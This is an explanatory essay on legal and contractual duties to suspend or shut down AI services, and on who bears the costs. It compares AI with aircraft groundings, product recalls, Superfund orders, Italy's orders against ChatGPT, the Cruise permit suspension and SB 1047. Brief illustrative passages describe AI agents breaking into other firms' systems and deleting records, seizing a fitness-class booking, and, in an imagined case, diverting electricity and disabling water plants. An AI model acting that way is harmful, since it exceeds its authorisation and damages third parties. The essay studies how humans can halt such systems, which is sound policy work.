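# Duties to suspend AI services on instruction, and who pays for harm to third parties

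## What a duty to suspend an AI service is, and which costs are at stake

A duty to suspend an AI service is a legal or contractual obligation to halt or limit the service when a specified event occurs or a specified party gives the instruction. Regulators already hold comparable powers over aircraft, cars and chemical plants. The issue became pressing for AI in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline for every customer.

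Suppose a company has trained a language model and offers it over the internet from a cloud company's machines. Several thousand businesses use the model to run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering complaints or paying invoices with little human supervision. Outside firms report that some of these agents are breaking into their systems and deleting records. Nobody yet knows how many agents are doing this, or why, but most are still doing their normal work. Someone has to decide whether to suspend the model, and for which customers, and either choice will probably cause losses.

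### The chain of actors

Five kinds of party are involved. The developer trained the model (EU law calls it the "provider"). The host owns the machines on which the model runs. The operator runs a service for users, and may be the developer itself or a business customer that has built a product on the model; EU law calls a business user of a system a "deployer". The user sets the agent its tasks. The third party has no contract with the operator but suffers the damage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives a small Australian example, in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class and left it to his agent, which allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place of a third party who already had one.

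*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, developers, application deployers, platforms (marketplaces, social networks) and end users. It also points out that one firm can occupy several stages. Google sells cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs its own Gemini assistant. A firm's role therefore depends on what it does in a particular service, and a duty that binds "the developer" may not reach the firm that can switch the service off.

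Where the switches are is a matter of engineering. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, separates the model from the program around it. A model asked to send an email produces only a request; the email goes out because a program with access to the email account acts on that request. On this basis he lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent:

- The developer can stop the model from producing new output.
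- The operator can cut the program's access to a tool, such as a payment system.
- The operator or its cloud company can shut down the server on which the program runs.
- The developer can stop the model's own servers from answering requests.
- A chip maker or regulator can withhold access to the processors underneath.
- A utility or data centre can cut the power.

None of these stops everything. If the developer in the example cuts off the model, the programs at several thousand businesses keep running, and commands they have already sent are still on their way to other systems. If one business shuts down its own program, the model keeps responding to all the others. An agent that loses one tool may retry or find another way to do the same thing. No halt at any of the six places recalls a message, reverses a payment, or restores a record that an agent has changed.

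Knowledge is spread just as unevenly along the chain. The businesses know what their agents are for, but Perez notes that they cannot inspect the model. A host can act very fast, and Curl and Rozenshtein compare cutting off cloud access to a bank freezing an account. But they also find that measures near the start of the chain are less precise, because a company that supplies computing power sees little of what its customers do with it. Measures closer to the use are more precise, but they require somebody who watches that use and has a reason to care about it.

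### From a blocked account to a recall

"Suspension" covers a range of measures, and much of the disagreement about whether to suspend is really about which one.

| Measure | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | One customer's or user's access | The service for everyone else |
| Disabling a capability | One function, such as web access, or answers on one subject | All other functions |
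| Reducing computing power | Some of the speed or volume of work | Every function, more slowly |
| Reverting to an earlier model | Whatever the newer model added | The service, at the older standard |
| Halting the service | All new output from the service | Customers' programs, and commands already issued |
| Withdrawal | Further supply | Use by those who already have the system |
| Recall | Use of what customers already have | Effects that the system has already produced |

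The first four are curtailments, meaning measures short of a full halt. In the example, blocking accounts is the obvious first step if someone can trace the harmful agents to particular customers. Perez reports that Chinese technical requirements for generative AI services include a rule of this kind, under which the company suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Disabling a capability suits a fault that many customers share. Anthropic built something similar into Claude Fable 5, where filters send requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, includes suspending an identified pattern of use, which falls between blocking accounts and disabling a capability. The bill also lists stopping the model's output, ending access and shutting the system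 down.

Reducing computing power is cruder because it slows useful agents as much as harmful ones, and it mostly just delays the harm. Reverting to an earlier model helps only if the newer one introduced the fault and the earlier one is still ready to run. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires its developers to describe a rollback plan and a way to turn features off, and to state how long each takes to reach every endpoint. The time matters because a rollback that takes two days to reach every customer would do little to contain agents that delete records in seconds.

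Withdrawal and recall come from product law and fit hosted services a little awkwardly. Withdrawal ends further supply. A developer could withdraw a model from new customers while existing ones kept using it. That would be milder than a halt, so the table is only roughly in order of severity. Recall reaches what customers already have, and the EU's AI Act defines it to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. A developer can do this to a hosted model from its own servers. Once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may be running a copy, and the developer cannot disable those copies. The nearest party able to do so may then be a host.

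A stronger measure is also not always safer. An abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. Perez sees the same difficulty with agents, because a system that stops halfway leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. If an agent has moved money out of one account but not yet into another, stopping it then is worse than letting it finish.

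### Where the instruction comes from

An operator may receive the instruction to stop from four quarters, and its legal position differs with each.

A statutory order comes from a public authority acting under legislation. Agencies can usually put such an order into effect without a judge's prior approval, and the courts review it afterwards. The operator has to obey, but it can cite the order when customers complain. Its protection from their claims depends on whether the law contains a safe harbour, a rule that shields a party from liability for doing what an order or statute required.

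A judge can issue an injunction at the request of an agency or a private claimant. US law on older hazards uses both court injunctions and agency orders. An occupational-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the workplace; the Secretary of Labor must petition a district court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. Courts need a claimant and time to hear the case, and the agents in the example would have worked through many databases before the first hearing. Perez considers both courts and agencies poorly equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

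A provider instruction is an order from a developer or host to a business customer to stop or limit its use of a model. It has force because of the contract, and because the sender can often cut off access itself if the customer does nothing. Some instructions are also required by statute. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, applies when a licensee alters a developer's system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The developer must revoke the licence within ninety-six hours of learning of the alteration, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Both duties are statutory, even though the customer receives what looks like a commercial notice.

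An informal government request is not legally binding. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, though under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Such requests are quick, and a company with many government dealings may find them hard to refuse. But a company that halts a running service on request has no order to show its customers, and a court may have nothing to review.

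Some duties to suspend apply without an instruction. Under the EU's AI Act, a business must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that this use presents a risk. The business has to make that judgment itself, though it may be the party that knows least about the model.

An instruction to suspend a service is useful only if the recipient can tell that it is genuine. In one case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone with a plausible request could sabotage a service that stops so easily. This is a reason to settle in advance who may give the instruction and how they prove their identity or authority.

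### Three kinds of cost

If the agents keep running, the third-party costs include the deleted data, the lost business and the bill for investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage. The victims have no contract to rely on, so they must base their claims on general law. Curl and Rozenshtein give the standard argument for letting them recover, that liability makes a firm bear costs it would otherwise shift to other people and so gives it a reason to prevent them. They add that liability deters less when the defendant could never pay the full amount, and that it works badly for harms that are large in total but too small for any one victim to sue over.

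How strongly this liability bears on an operator also depends on the standard that courts apply. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove that the company was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to go that far under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Of these, monitoring is the one that matters for suspension. An operator has a fair defence if it had no warning, but a much weaker one if it received fifty complaints by ten o'clock and left the service running. A victim must also choose whom to sue, since responsibility may fall on the developer, the host, the business that deployed the agent or the user who tasked it. The more ways a court might divide the damages among them, the easier it is for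 each to hope that another will pay most of them.

If the service stops, several thousand businesses are left with unpaid invoices and unanswered complaints, which then affects their own customers. The losses can extend well beyond the parties to the contract. California's S.B. 1047, a shutdown bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The losses can also continue after the halt ends. After the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, rigs left the area and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

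The state pays the remaining cost. Police, cyber-security agencies and emergency services spend money on the response, and may keep spending after the system has stopped. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is stopped, the plants take days to return to capacity, and somebody has to supply the population with water in the meantime. A fine need not cover this spending, because its size depends on the breach rather than on what the state spent. To recover its costs, the state needs a legal claim against the party responsible.

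The first two costs give the operator opposing incentives. Liability to third parties encourages it to halt the service, since every further hour of operation may add to their claims, while liability to customers discourages it, since every hour offline may add to theirs. An operator that owed money only to its customers would tend to keep a dangerous service running, and one that owed money only to outsiders might shut down at the first false alarm. The two incentives are rarely equal, because customers are known, have contracts and begin to lose money as soon as the service stops, whereas outsiders are scattered and may take months to prove who harmed them. Public spending affects the operator's incentives only if the state can recover the money, which usually gives the operator another reason to halt.

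### A credible halt

A halt is credible when the authority would order it if needed and the operator would carry it out, given what each stands to lose. Neither a statutory power to order a halt nor a working off-switch is enough to make it credible.

Officials need the legal power to suspend a service and enough evidence to use it, and they must be willing to take responsibility for the result. If they stop a service that thousands of businesses depend on and the danger proves slight, they will have to answer to those businesses, and perhaps to a court. The range of measures therefore matters, because officials who can order only a complete shutdown may hold back when they would readily have ordered a company to block some accounts. Officials can also be too ready to give orders. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut companies off from computing power could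 turn it against firms that the governing party dislikes. An operator that suspects such a motive will fight an order it might otherwise have obeyed.

The operator needs the technical means to stop at the right place, and it must expect to lose more by refusing than by complying. Its expected loss from refusing depends on the size and likelihood of fines and damages; Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Contracts and any safe harbour largely determine what it expects to lose by complying. Whether existing fines and liability are enough to make refusal the worse option is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a rich developer and a small business running one agent.

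These conditions often fall to different parties. Perez describes a general pattern in which whoever has the legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical capacity, whoever first sees the danger may have neither, and whoever profits from the system may not want to interrupt it. In the example, suppose that the harmful agents belong to forty accounts and that the regulator's only power is to close the model to everyone. The regulator will probably wait for better evidence. The developer could block the forty accounts within minutes, but it has no order to rely on, the forty customers may sue it, and the victims' claims may never reach court. The outside firms, which saw the damage first, can only write to the regulator and the developer.

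## Before AI: recalls, aircraft groundings and clean-up orders

Other industries faced the problem of the forty accounts long before AI. Someone had to halt a useful activity on incomplete evidence, and someone had to pay for the damage and the halt. US aviation law lets the regulator ground aircraft very quickly, but leaves contracts and lawsuits to determine who pays. Recall law makes the manufacturer pay to fix its product, but not much else. The federal hazardous waste statute goes furthest. It lets the government order a clean-up, charge the cost to whoever is responsible, and seek several times that amount from a company that refuses without good reason.

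### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), left the aircraft in service. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive about flight-control software that, according to Business Jet Traveler, could force the aircraft into a dive if a sensor sent it faulty data. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

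Other regulators acted before the FAA did. *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), a directive from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, took effect on the evening of 12 March. *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (Axios, 2019) reports that airlines and regulators from dozens of countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still reaffirming its safety. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reports that its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, signed the order and President Trump announced it. Boeing said that it had recommended a suspension that same day. By then, keeping the aircraft in the air had probably become riskier for the FAA than grounding it, since a third crash would have left it defending a position that many of its peers had abandoned. A regulator that acts first against a service run by a single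 company can't point to its peers' decisions to support its own.

Elwell issued his order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), without claiming to know why the aircraft had crashed. It relied on new information from the wreckage and newly refined satellite tracking data, which together pointed to "some similarities" between the two flights that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". Federal law allows the Administrator to issue an order that takes effect at once if he determines that a safety emergency requires immediate action, and it did not require Elwell to establish the cause first.

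The grounding order allowed MAX aircraft already in flight to continue to their next planned landing but not to take off again. Airlines could obtain permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair, and Boeing could still fly the MAX to test design changes. An order against an AI service would need similar exceptions. An agent halfway through a payment may need time to finish it. The developer must also be able to run the suspended model in a test environment, or it will struggle to show that it has fixed the fault.

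The sanctions are harder to apply to AI services. An airline that ignored the order risked a civil penalty for every flight, up to $13,333 each for a small business, and could lose its operating certificate. For a large carrier, losing the certificate surely mattered more than the fine. A hosted model may answer millions of requests in a day, so penalties per request would quickly add up to an absurd sum, and its developer holds no federal operating licence that a US regulator could revoke.

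Anyone with a substantial interest in the grounding could petition a federal court of appeals within sixty days. The order remained in force until the FAA changed or rescinded it, so an airline contesting it had to keep its aircraft grounded in the meantime. California's 2026 proposal would likewise make AI orders binding while they are under review.

The FAA imposed the grounding three days after the second crash and took twenty months to begin lifting it. By the time it rescinded the grounding in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the agency had established that the two accidents had a common cause. It proposed corrective measures in August 2020, considered public comments, and approved Boeing's amended design on 17 November. The next day it issued a directive requiring US airlines to correct every existing aircraft before flying it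 again. Newly built aircraft could enter service as soon as they received certificates under the amended design. Airlines also had to carry out maintenance and retrain their pilots. Perez finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a halt is lifted, a serious gap because a company has less reason to fight a halt if it knows what will end it.

Neither the grounding order nor the rescission dealt with the airlines' losses from unusable aircraft and cancelled flights, so the airlines sought compensation from Boeing. Boeing's accounts for 2019 recorded roughly $8.3 billion for concessions to 737 MAX customers. In January 2021, nearly two years after the grounding, Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and its agreement with the US Justice Department included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines. Boeing therefore covered a good part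 of the losses, but through commercial negotiation and a criminal settlement. The airlines were also in an unusually strong bargaining position because they were large, few in number, and had aircraft on order that Boeing wanted them to accept. Several thousand small businesses on an AI developer's standard terms would have far less leverage.

### Recalls and the duty to pay for the remedy

Recall law includes a statutory duty to pay. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a firm that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. After offering a hearing, the Commission can order the firm to stop distributing the product, notify the public, and repair, replace or refund it. The firm cannot charge consumers for the remedy and must reimburse their reasonable and foreseeable expenses in obtaining it. The Commission can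 also make one firm in the supply chain reimburse another for carrying out the order. Firms agree to most recalls without a formal order.

A vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It must also repair or replace the vehicle, generally without charge, or refund its price. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, the agency can investigate, hear the manufacturer's response, and order a recall.

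Both statutes cover the cost of fixing the product. A driver whose brakes fail gets new brakes under the recall, but anyone hurt in the resulting crash must bring a separate claim. With hosted AI, the repair may be cheap, because a developer can replace a faulty model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring in their cars one at a time. A refund would cover only the subscription fee. If agents have deleted other firms' records, a recall rule copied directly from product law would make the developer pay for only the smallest part of the loss.

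The separate claim runs into a further limit when the complaint is that the manufacturer failed to recall. Section 11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (American Law Institute, 1998) sets out a narrow rule for such cases. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, which courts often follow but need not. Section 11 has two conditions:

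- A government directive, issued under a statute or regulation, specifically requires the seller to recall the product, or the seller undertakes a recall without such a directive.
- The seller fails to act as a reasonable person would in carrying out the recall.

The seller is then liable for harm that the failure caused. Without a directive or a voluntary recall, section 11 gives the victim no claim for the failure to recall, however clear the danger had become. The victim may still have a claim that the product was defective when sold, or that the seller should have warned of the danger after the sale. The drafters limited the duty because manufacturers keep improving their products, and having to recall older versions after every safety improvement would make improvement very expensive. They also thought agencies better placed than courts to decide when a recall is worth its cost.

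In the earlier example, section 11 would make the regulator's order useful to victims as well as to the regulator. Suppose the order arrives at noon and the developer, which could have complied within minutes, halts the model at 6 p.m. A victim could seek compensation under section 11 for records the agents deleted during the avoidable delay, but would need another claim for records deleted that morning. The rule also gives the developer a reason to hesitate before acting on its own, because a company can be liable for bungling a voluntary recall, but section 11 imposes no liability for never starting one.

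A developer could cite section 11 to argue that it had no duty to halt an AI service without an order, but the argument is weaker for a running service than for a car or a toaster. Section 11 covers products that have left the seller's hands, and much of the burden that worried its drafters comes from finding and retrieving them. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and whoever operates it is still performing the activity that causes the harm. Failing to halt it therefore looks more like ordinary carelessness in running a business than like failure to retrieve something sold years ago. Courts may also disagree about whether a hosted service is a product at all.

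### How a Superfund order works

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) in 1980, largely to deal with abandoned hazardous waste. It is commonly called Superfund, after the public fund that can pay for clean-ups. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes three basic options under the Act: clean up a site and recover the cost from those responsible, compel them to do the work, or settle with them.

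Under Section 106, titled *Abatement actions* in the U.S. Code, the government can compel a clean-up by seeking a court order or issuing its own. It must first determine that "there may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" from an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance. Like the FAA in 2019, EPA can act on a possibility, but it must identify a substance and a facility.

Under section 107, as codified in the U.S. Code, the liable parties include the present owner and operator of a site, whoever owned or operated it when the waste was disposed of there, companies that arranged for the disposal, and some transporters. Liability is strict, with narrow defences for acts of God, acts of war, and certain conduct of unrelated third parties. The government can recover the cost of its clean-up. Private parties can recover their own necessary response costs if these are consistent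 with the national contingency plan, a federal plan for dealing with releases. Liable parties must also pay for damage to natural resources and the cost of health studies, but section 107 does not cover personal injury or lost business, such as the income a restaurant loses when pollution in a nearby river keeps customers away.

Two further provisions in section 107 are relevant to a chain of developers, hosts and operators. A responsible party cannot transfer its liability by contract, although it may arrange insurance or an indemnity. The government can therefore still collect from the responsible party, which must then seek the money from whoever agreed to cover the loss. The section also protects people who help in a clean-up at the direction of the official in charge, unless they are negligent. A cloud host that cut off a dangerous model on instruction would want similar protection.

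A company that receives a section 106 order generally cannot challenge it in federal court straight away, because section 113(h) bars review at that stage (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 2004). The company can comply and seek repayment afterwards, or refuse and wait for EPA to sue.

A company that complies with an EPA clean-up order has sixty days after finishing the work to petition for repayment from the Superfund, with interest. If EPA refuses, the company has thirty days to sue. To be repaid, it must prove that it was not liable and that its costs were reasonable. A liable company can still recover the cost of any part of the work that EPA chose arbitrarily or unlawfully.

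If a company refuses a clean-up order without sufficient cause, a court may impose daily fines. The company may also owe punitive damages of between one and three times the costs that its refusal caused the fund. In *United States v. Parsons* (1991), the trial judge awarded $2.26 million, three times what the government had spent. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could recover its costs on top of the punitive damages, so the total could reach four times the clean-up bill, or about $3.01 million.

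The outcomes below are for a hypothetical order requiring work that would cost $10 million, whether the company or EPA does it. They exclude interest, legal fees and daily fines.

| The company's choice | What a court later finds | What the company pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Liable, and EPA chose the work properly | $10 million |
| Complies | Liable, but $3 million of the work was arbitrary | $7 million |
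| Complies | Not liable | Nothing, after repayment |
| Refuses, and EPA does the work | Not liable | Nothing |
| Refuses, and EPA does the work | Liable, but had sufficient cause to refuse | $10 million |
| Refuses, and EPA does the work | Liable, without sufficient cause | $20 million to $40 million, if the court awards punitive damages |

A year of refusal could add as much as $26.1 million in daily fines to the last row, more than twice the price of the work. Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $25,000 a day in 1986, and the government now adjusts it for inflation. Crowell & Moring's *Yes, Inflation Affects Everything*, a law firm's summary, gives the 2025 maximum for an initial CERCLA violation as $71,545 a day. The 2025 amounts still apply because OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, left them unchanged.

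The right to repayment may do as much to secure compliance as the penalties, which attract most of the attention. Suppose the company puts its chance of proving that it is not liable at 80 per cent, and expects the maximum punitive damages if it refuses and loses. Refusing has an expected cost of $8 million, which is 20 per cent of $40 million. Without a right to repayment, complying would cost $10 million whatever the outcome, so the company would do better to refuse. With repayment, complying has an expected cost of $2 million, so the company would do better to comply. This calculation slightly overstates the scheme's benefit, because the company must find $10 million at the start and may wait years to get it back. Even so, a penalty of the same size works much better when a company that complies can recover its money by proving that it is not liable.

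### *General Electric v. Jackson*

General Electric (GE) had received at least 68 clean-up orders and was taking part in work at 79 active sites where it might receive more. In 2000 it sued EPA, arguing that the orders deprived companies of property without due process of law. GE said the penalties for refusing were so severe that companies had to obey before any neutral judge had heard them.

In June 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the argument in *General Electric Company v. Jackson*, reasoning that a company that refuses an order does get a hearing. EPA must either sue to enforce the order or clean up the site and sue for the cost, and either way the company can contest the order before it pays anything. The trial judge decides liability without deferring to EPA, although the company has to prove that it is not liable. A company faces penalties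 only if the order was proper, its refusal was wilful and without sufficient cause, and the judge thinks penalties appropriate. Earlier Supreme Court cases had struck down penalties so large that they deterred people from going to court, but had accepted large fines where a good-faith defence was available. The D.C. Circuit found CERCLA's defence close enough to a good-faith defence.

The two sides also disagreed about what the low rate of refusal showed. GE's own expert had found 75 instances of non-compliance among the 1,638 most recent recipients of EPA's orders, or 4.6 per cent. The trial court took this as a sign that companies could refuse if they wanted to. Business groups supporting GE thought that so few refusals showed coercion. The appeals judges offered another explanation, that companies complied because EPA's orders were generally accurate and would survive review. Donald Fowler,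 who represented GE, returned to the point in *Giving PRPs Their Due* (Fowler, 2011). He counted more than 1,700 orders to roughly 5,400 parties, for work worth over $5 billion. Only a handful of the orders had ever reached a court, which he blamed on the statute.

The 4.6 per cent refusal rate is evidence that the orders were effective, since more than nineteen in twenty recipients complied. It does not show whether the orders were fair, because recipients could have complied either from fear or because they thought EPA was right.

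GE also complained that an order damaged its share price, brand and access to credit as soon as EPA issued it. The court held that the Constitution did not protect the company against these losses, because they resulted from the market's reaction and not from the loss of any legal right. The Supreme Court declined to take GE's appeal on 6 June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2011). An order to halt an AI service would interfere much more directly than a fall in share price, because it would stop the provider from selling something, and the provider would probably have a stronger claim to a prompt hearing.

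### From a polluted site to a hosted service

The D.C. Circuit could treat refusal as an acceptable route to a hearing partly because a refusal under CERCLA need not leave the danger in place. EPA can send its own contractors to the site and dispute the cost with the company later. The government has no equivalent option for a model on a company's servers. If the operator refuses, the government must find someone else who can shut the model off, most likely the host, and the agents keep deleting records in the meantime. The FAA's rule that a company obeys first and litigates afterwards is a better fit for fast-moving digital harm. The court left open whether CERCLA could do without a prior hearing in a true emergency, and it noted that EPA must give notice and take comments before issuing an order. An authority trying to halt an AI service within the hour would have no time for notice and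 comments, so the decision gives it only limited support.

Punitive damages under CERCLA are a multiple of what the refusal cost the fund, so the formula also works poorly when there is no government clean-up. Suppose an operator ignores an order to halt, the government spends $200,000 investigating, and outside firms lose $50 million. Three times the government's cost is $600,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. The multiplier would influence the operator's decision only if its base included the outside firms' losses.

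The right to repayment has a similar problem. CERCLA repays the reasonable cost of the work that the order required. A company that halts an AI service may do almost no work, yet lose millions in revenue and face claims from its customers. Repaying only the cost of complying would give it almost nothing. A broader right would make orders much easier for companies to accept, but every mistaken order would be expensive for the state, and officials might become slower to issue any order. CERCLA reduces this problem by paying from the fund. An AI statute would need a comparable source of money, perhaps a levy on developers.

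Even with a suitable statute, claimants would have to prove their costs, which is comparatively easy for a polluted site. The site has a boundary, chemists can test the soil, and contractors send invoices. Courts can use the national contingency plan to judge whether the spending was proper. Under CERCLA, the government also does not have to trace each barrel to a careless act, because owning or operating the site can be enough to make a company liable.

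Suppose instead that the agents from the forty accounts have probed a thousand firms. Twenty have lost records, and the rest have each spent a day checking their systems and found nothing. Much of the cost is the time of employees whom the firms would have paid anyway. Some firms may have bought security software they already needed, and few can show which model was behind the traffic in their logs. A legislature could solve part of this problem by borrowing from CERCLA, which treats monitoring and assessing a threatened release as part of the response. Under an equivalent rule, the 980 firms that found nothing could recover the reasonable cost of checking. Someone would still have to show that the agents had probed those firms, and the developer or operator that would have to pay probably has the best records of that.

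## 2023 to 2025: the first AI suspensions and the first shutdown bill

The first authorities to halt AI services used laws written for other purposes. Italy's data-protection authority relied on privacy law, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles relied on permit conditions. California's legislature then passed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

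### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. The order relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. ChatGPT could hardly serve users in Italy without processing their data, so the order in effect suspended the service there. OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy and kept the service running elsewhere. It could do this because the order depended on where people were. The US order of June 2026 depended on users' nationality instead, and Perez notes that Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality.

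Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority's final decision in the case, recounts its original concerns, which included the use of personal data to train the model, false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over thirteen. Ten days before the order, OpenAI had also suffered a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (AGI, 2023), an Italian news agency's report. The Garante could act on a suspected breach of the GDPR without having to show that anyone had lost money or been physically harmed.

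OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
- let people in Italy object to that use
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased
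- show users the privacy notice when they registered or returned to the service
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it relied on its "legitimate interest" instead of their consent
- ask users their age before letting them back in.

For the other two conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for verifying users' ages. The halt would end once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions, although the Garante reserved the right to intervene again if it found the changes inadequate. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, less than a month after the order. It could do so quickly in large part because the list set out exactly what it had to do, and it could do most of it by changing its website.

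The conditions also reflect the limits of the Garante's powers. OpenAI had to give people a way to complain about its answers, but it did not have to show that the answers had become more accurate. Privacy law would have been a poor basis for demanding, for example, a test of whether the model could help someone break into a computer.

The Garante kept investigating after the service returned. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

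The Garante used the same kind of power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, when it ordered two of the group's companies to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Negotiating conditions for the service's return had worked with OpenAI, but it was of little use here because a company that denies the authority's jurisdiction has little reason to negotiate. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so the order could not affect copies that other people held.

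### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck and trapped her. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds, all from the state's rules on autonomous vehicles. The department determined that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety, that Cruise's conduct made testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and that public safety required an immediate suspension. The accusation of misrepresentation concerned video of the collision. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self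 Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the DMV complained that Cruise had not at first supplied the full video, while a Cruise spokesperson said the company had shared it proactively and swiftly.

The dispute matters for AI services because a regulator judging a hosted model would depend even more on the company's own records than one judging a car, since bystanders can at least see a car hit someone. If misleading the regulator is a reason to suspend a service, the company has an incentive to disclose even embarrassing records.

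The DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so its order was a curtailment. Cruise went further and halted its driverless service across the United States. It had five days to appeal the suspension. The department set no end date but gave Cruise a list of steps to take before applying for reinstatement. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

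The suspension was quick and simple because Cruise needed a state permit to operate, and the DMV could withdraw it without asking a court to close the business. No comparable permit existed for offering a language model to the public.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, reached the governor at the end of August 2024. It would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that further trained a covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

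Before beginning training, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models, copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. This excluded copies outside the developer's control, such as those made from published or stolen weights. The definition also didn't cover partial shutdowns, so in the earlier example, where forty accounts run the harmful agents, a developer could have met the requirement without being able to block those accounts separately.

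SB 1047 would have required a developer to set the conditions under which it would shut down, describe them in a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and follow the protocol as written. If one of the conditions arose and the developer carried on, the state Attorney General could have sued for breach of the protocol and asked a court for an injunction. The bill would not have given any official an express power to order a shutdown, despite its reputation as a shutdown bill.

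A developer that sets its own conditions for a shutdown has a reason to make them narrow. The bill partly addressed this by letting a court compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. That would have discouraged a developer from being much laxer than its competitors, but it would not have helped if all of them were lax.

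In a shutdown, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty was weak, because the developer would have weighed the risk alone, with no obligation to warn a hospital or power company or to help it arrange a substitute. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A few thousand businesses with unpaid invoices would probably not have qualified, so the developer could have ignored their losses.

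#### The duty on cloud companies

SB 1047 would have placed a parallel duty on anyone operating a large computing cluster, including the main cloud companies. A cluster was covered if it could be used to train AI, had very fast internal connections, and could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Training a model at that speed would reach the bill's training threshold in about twelve days.

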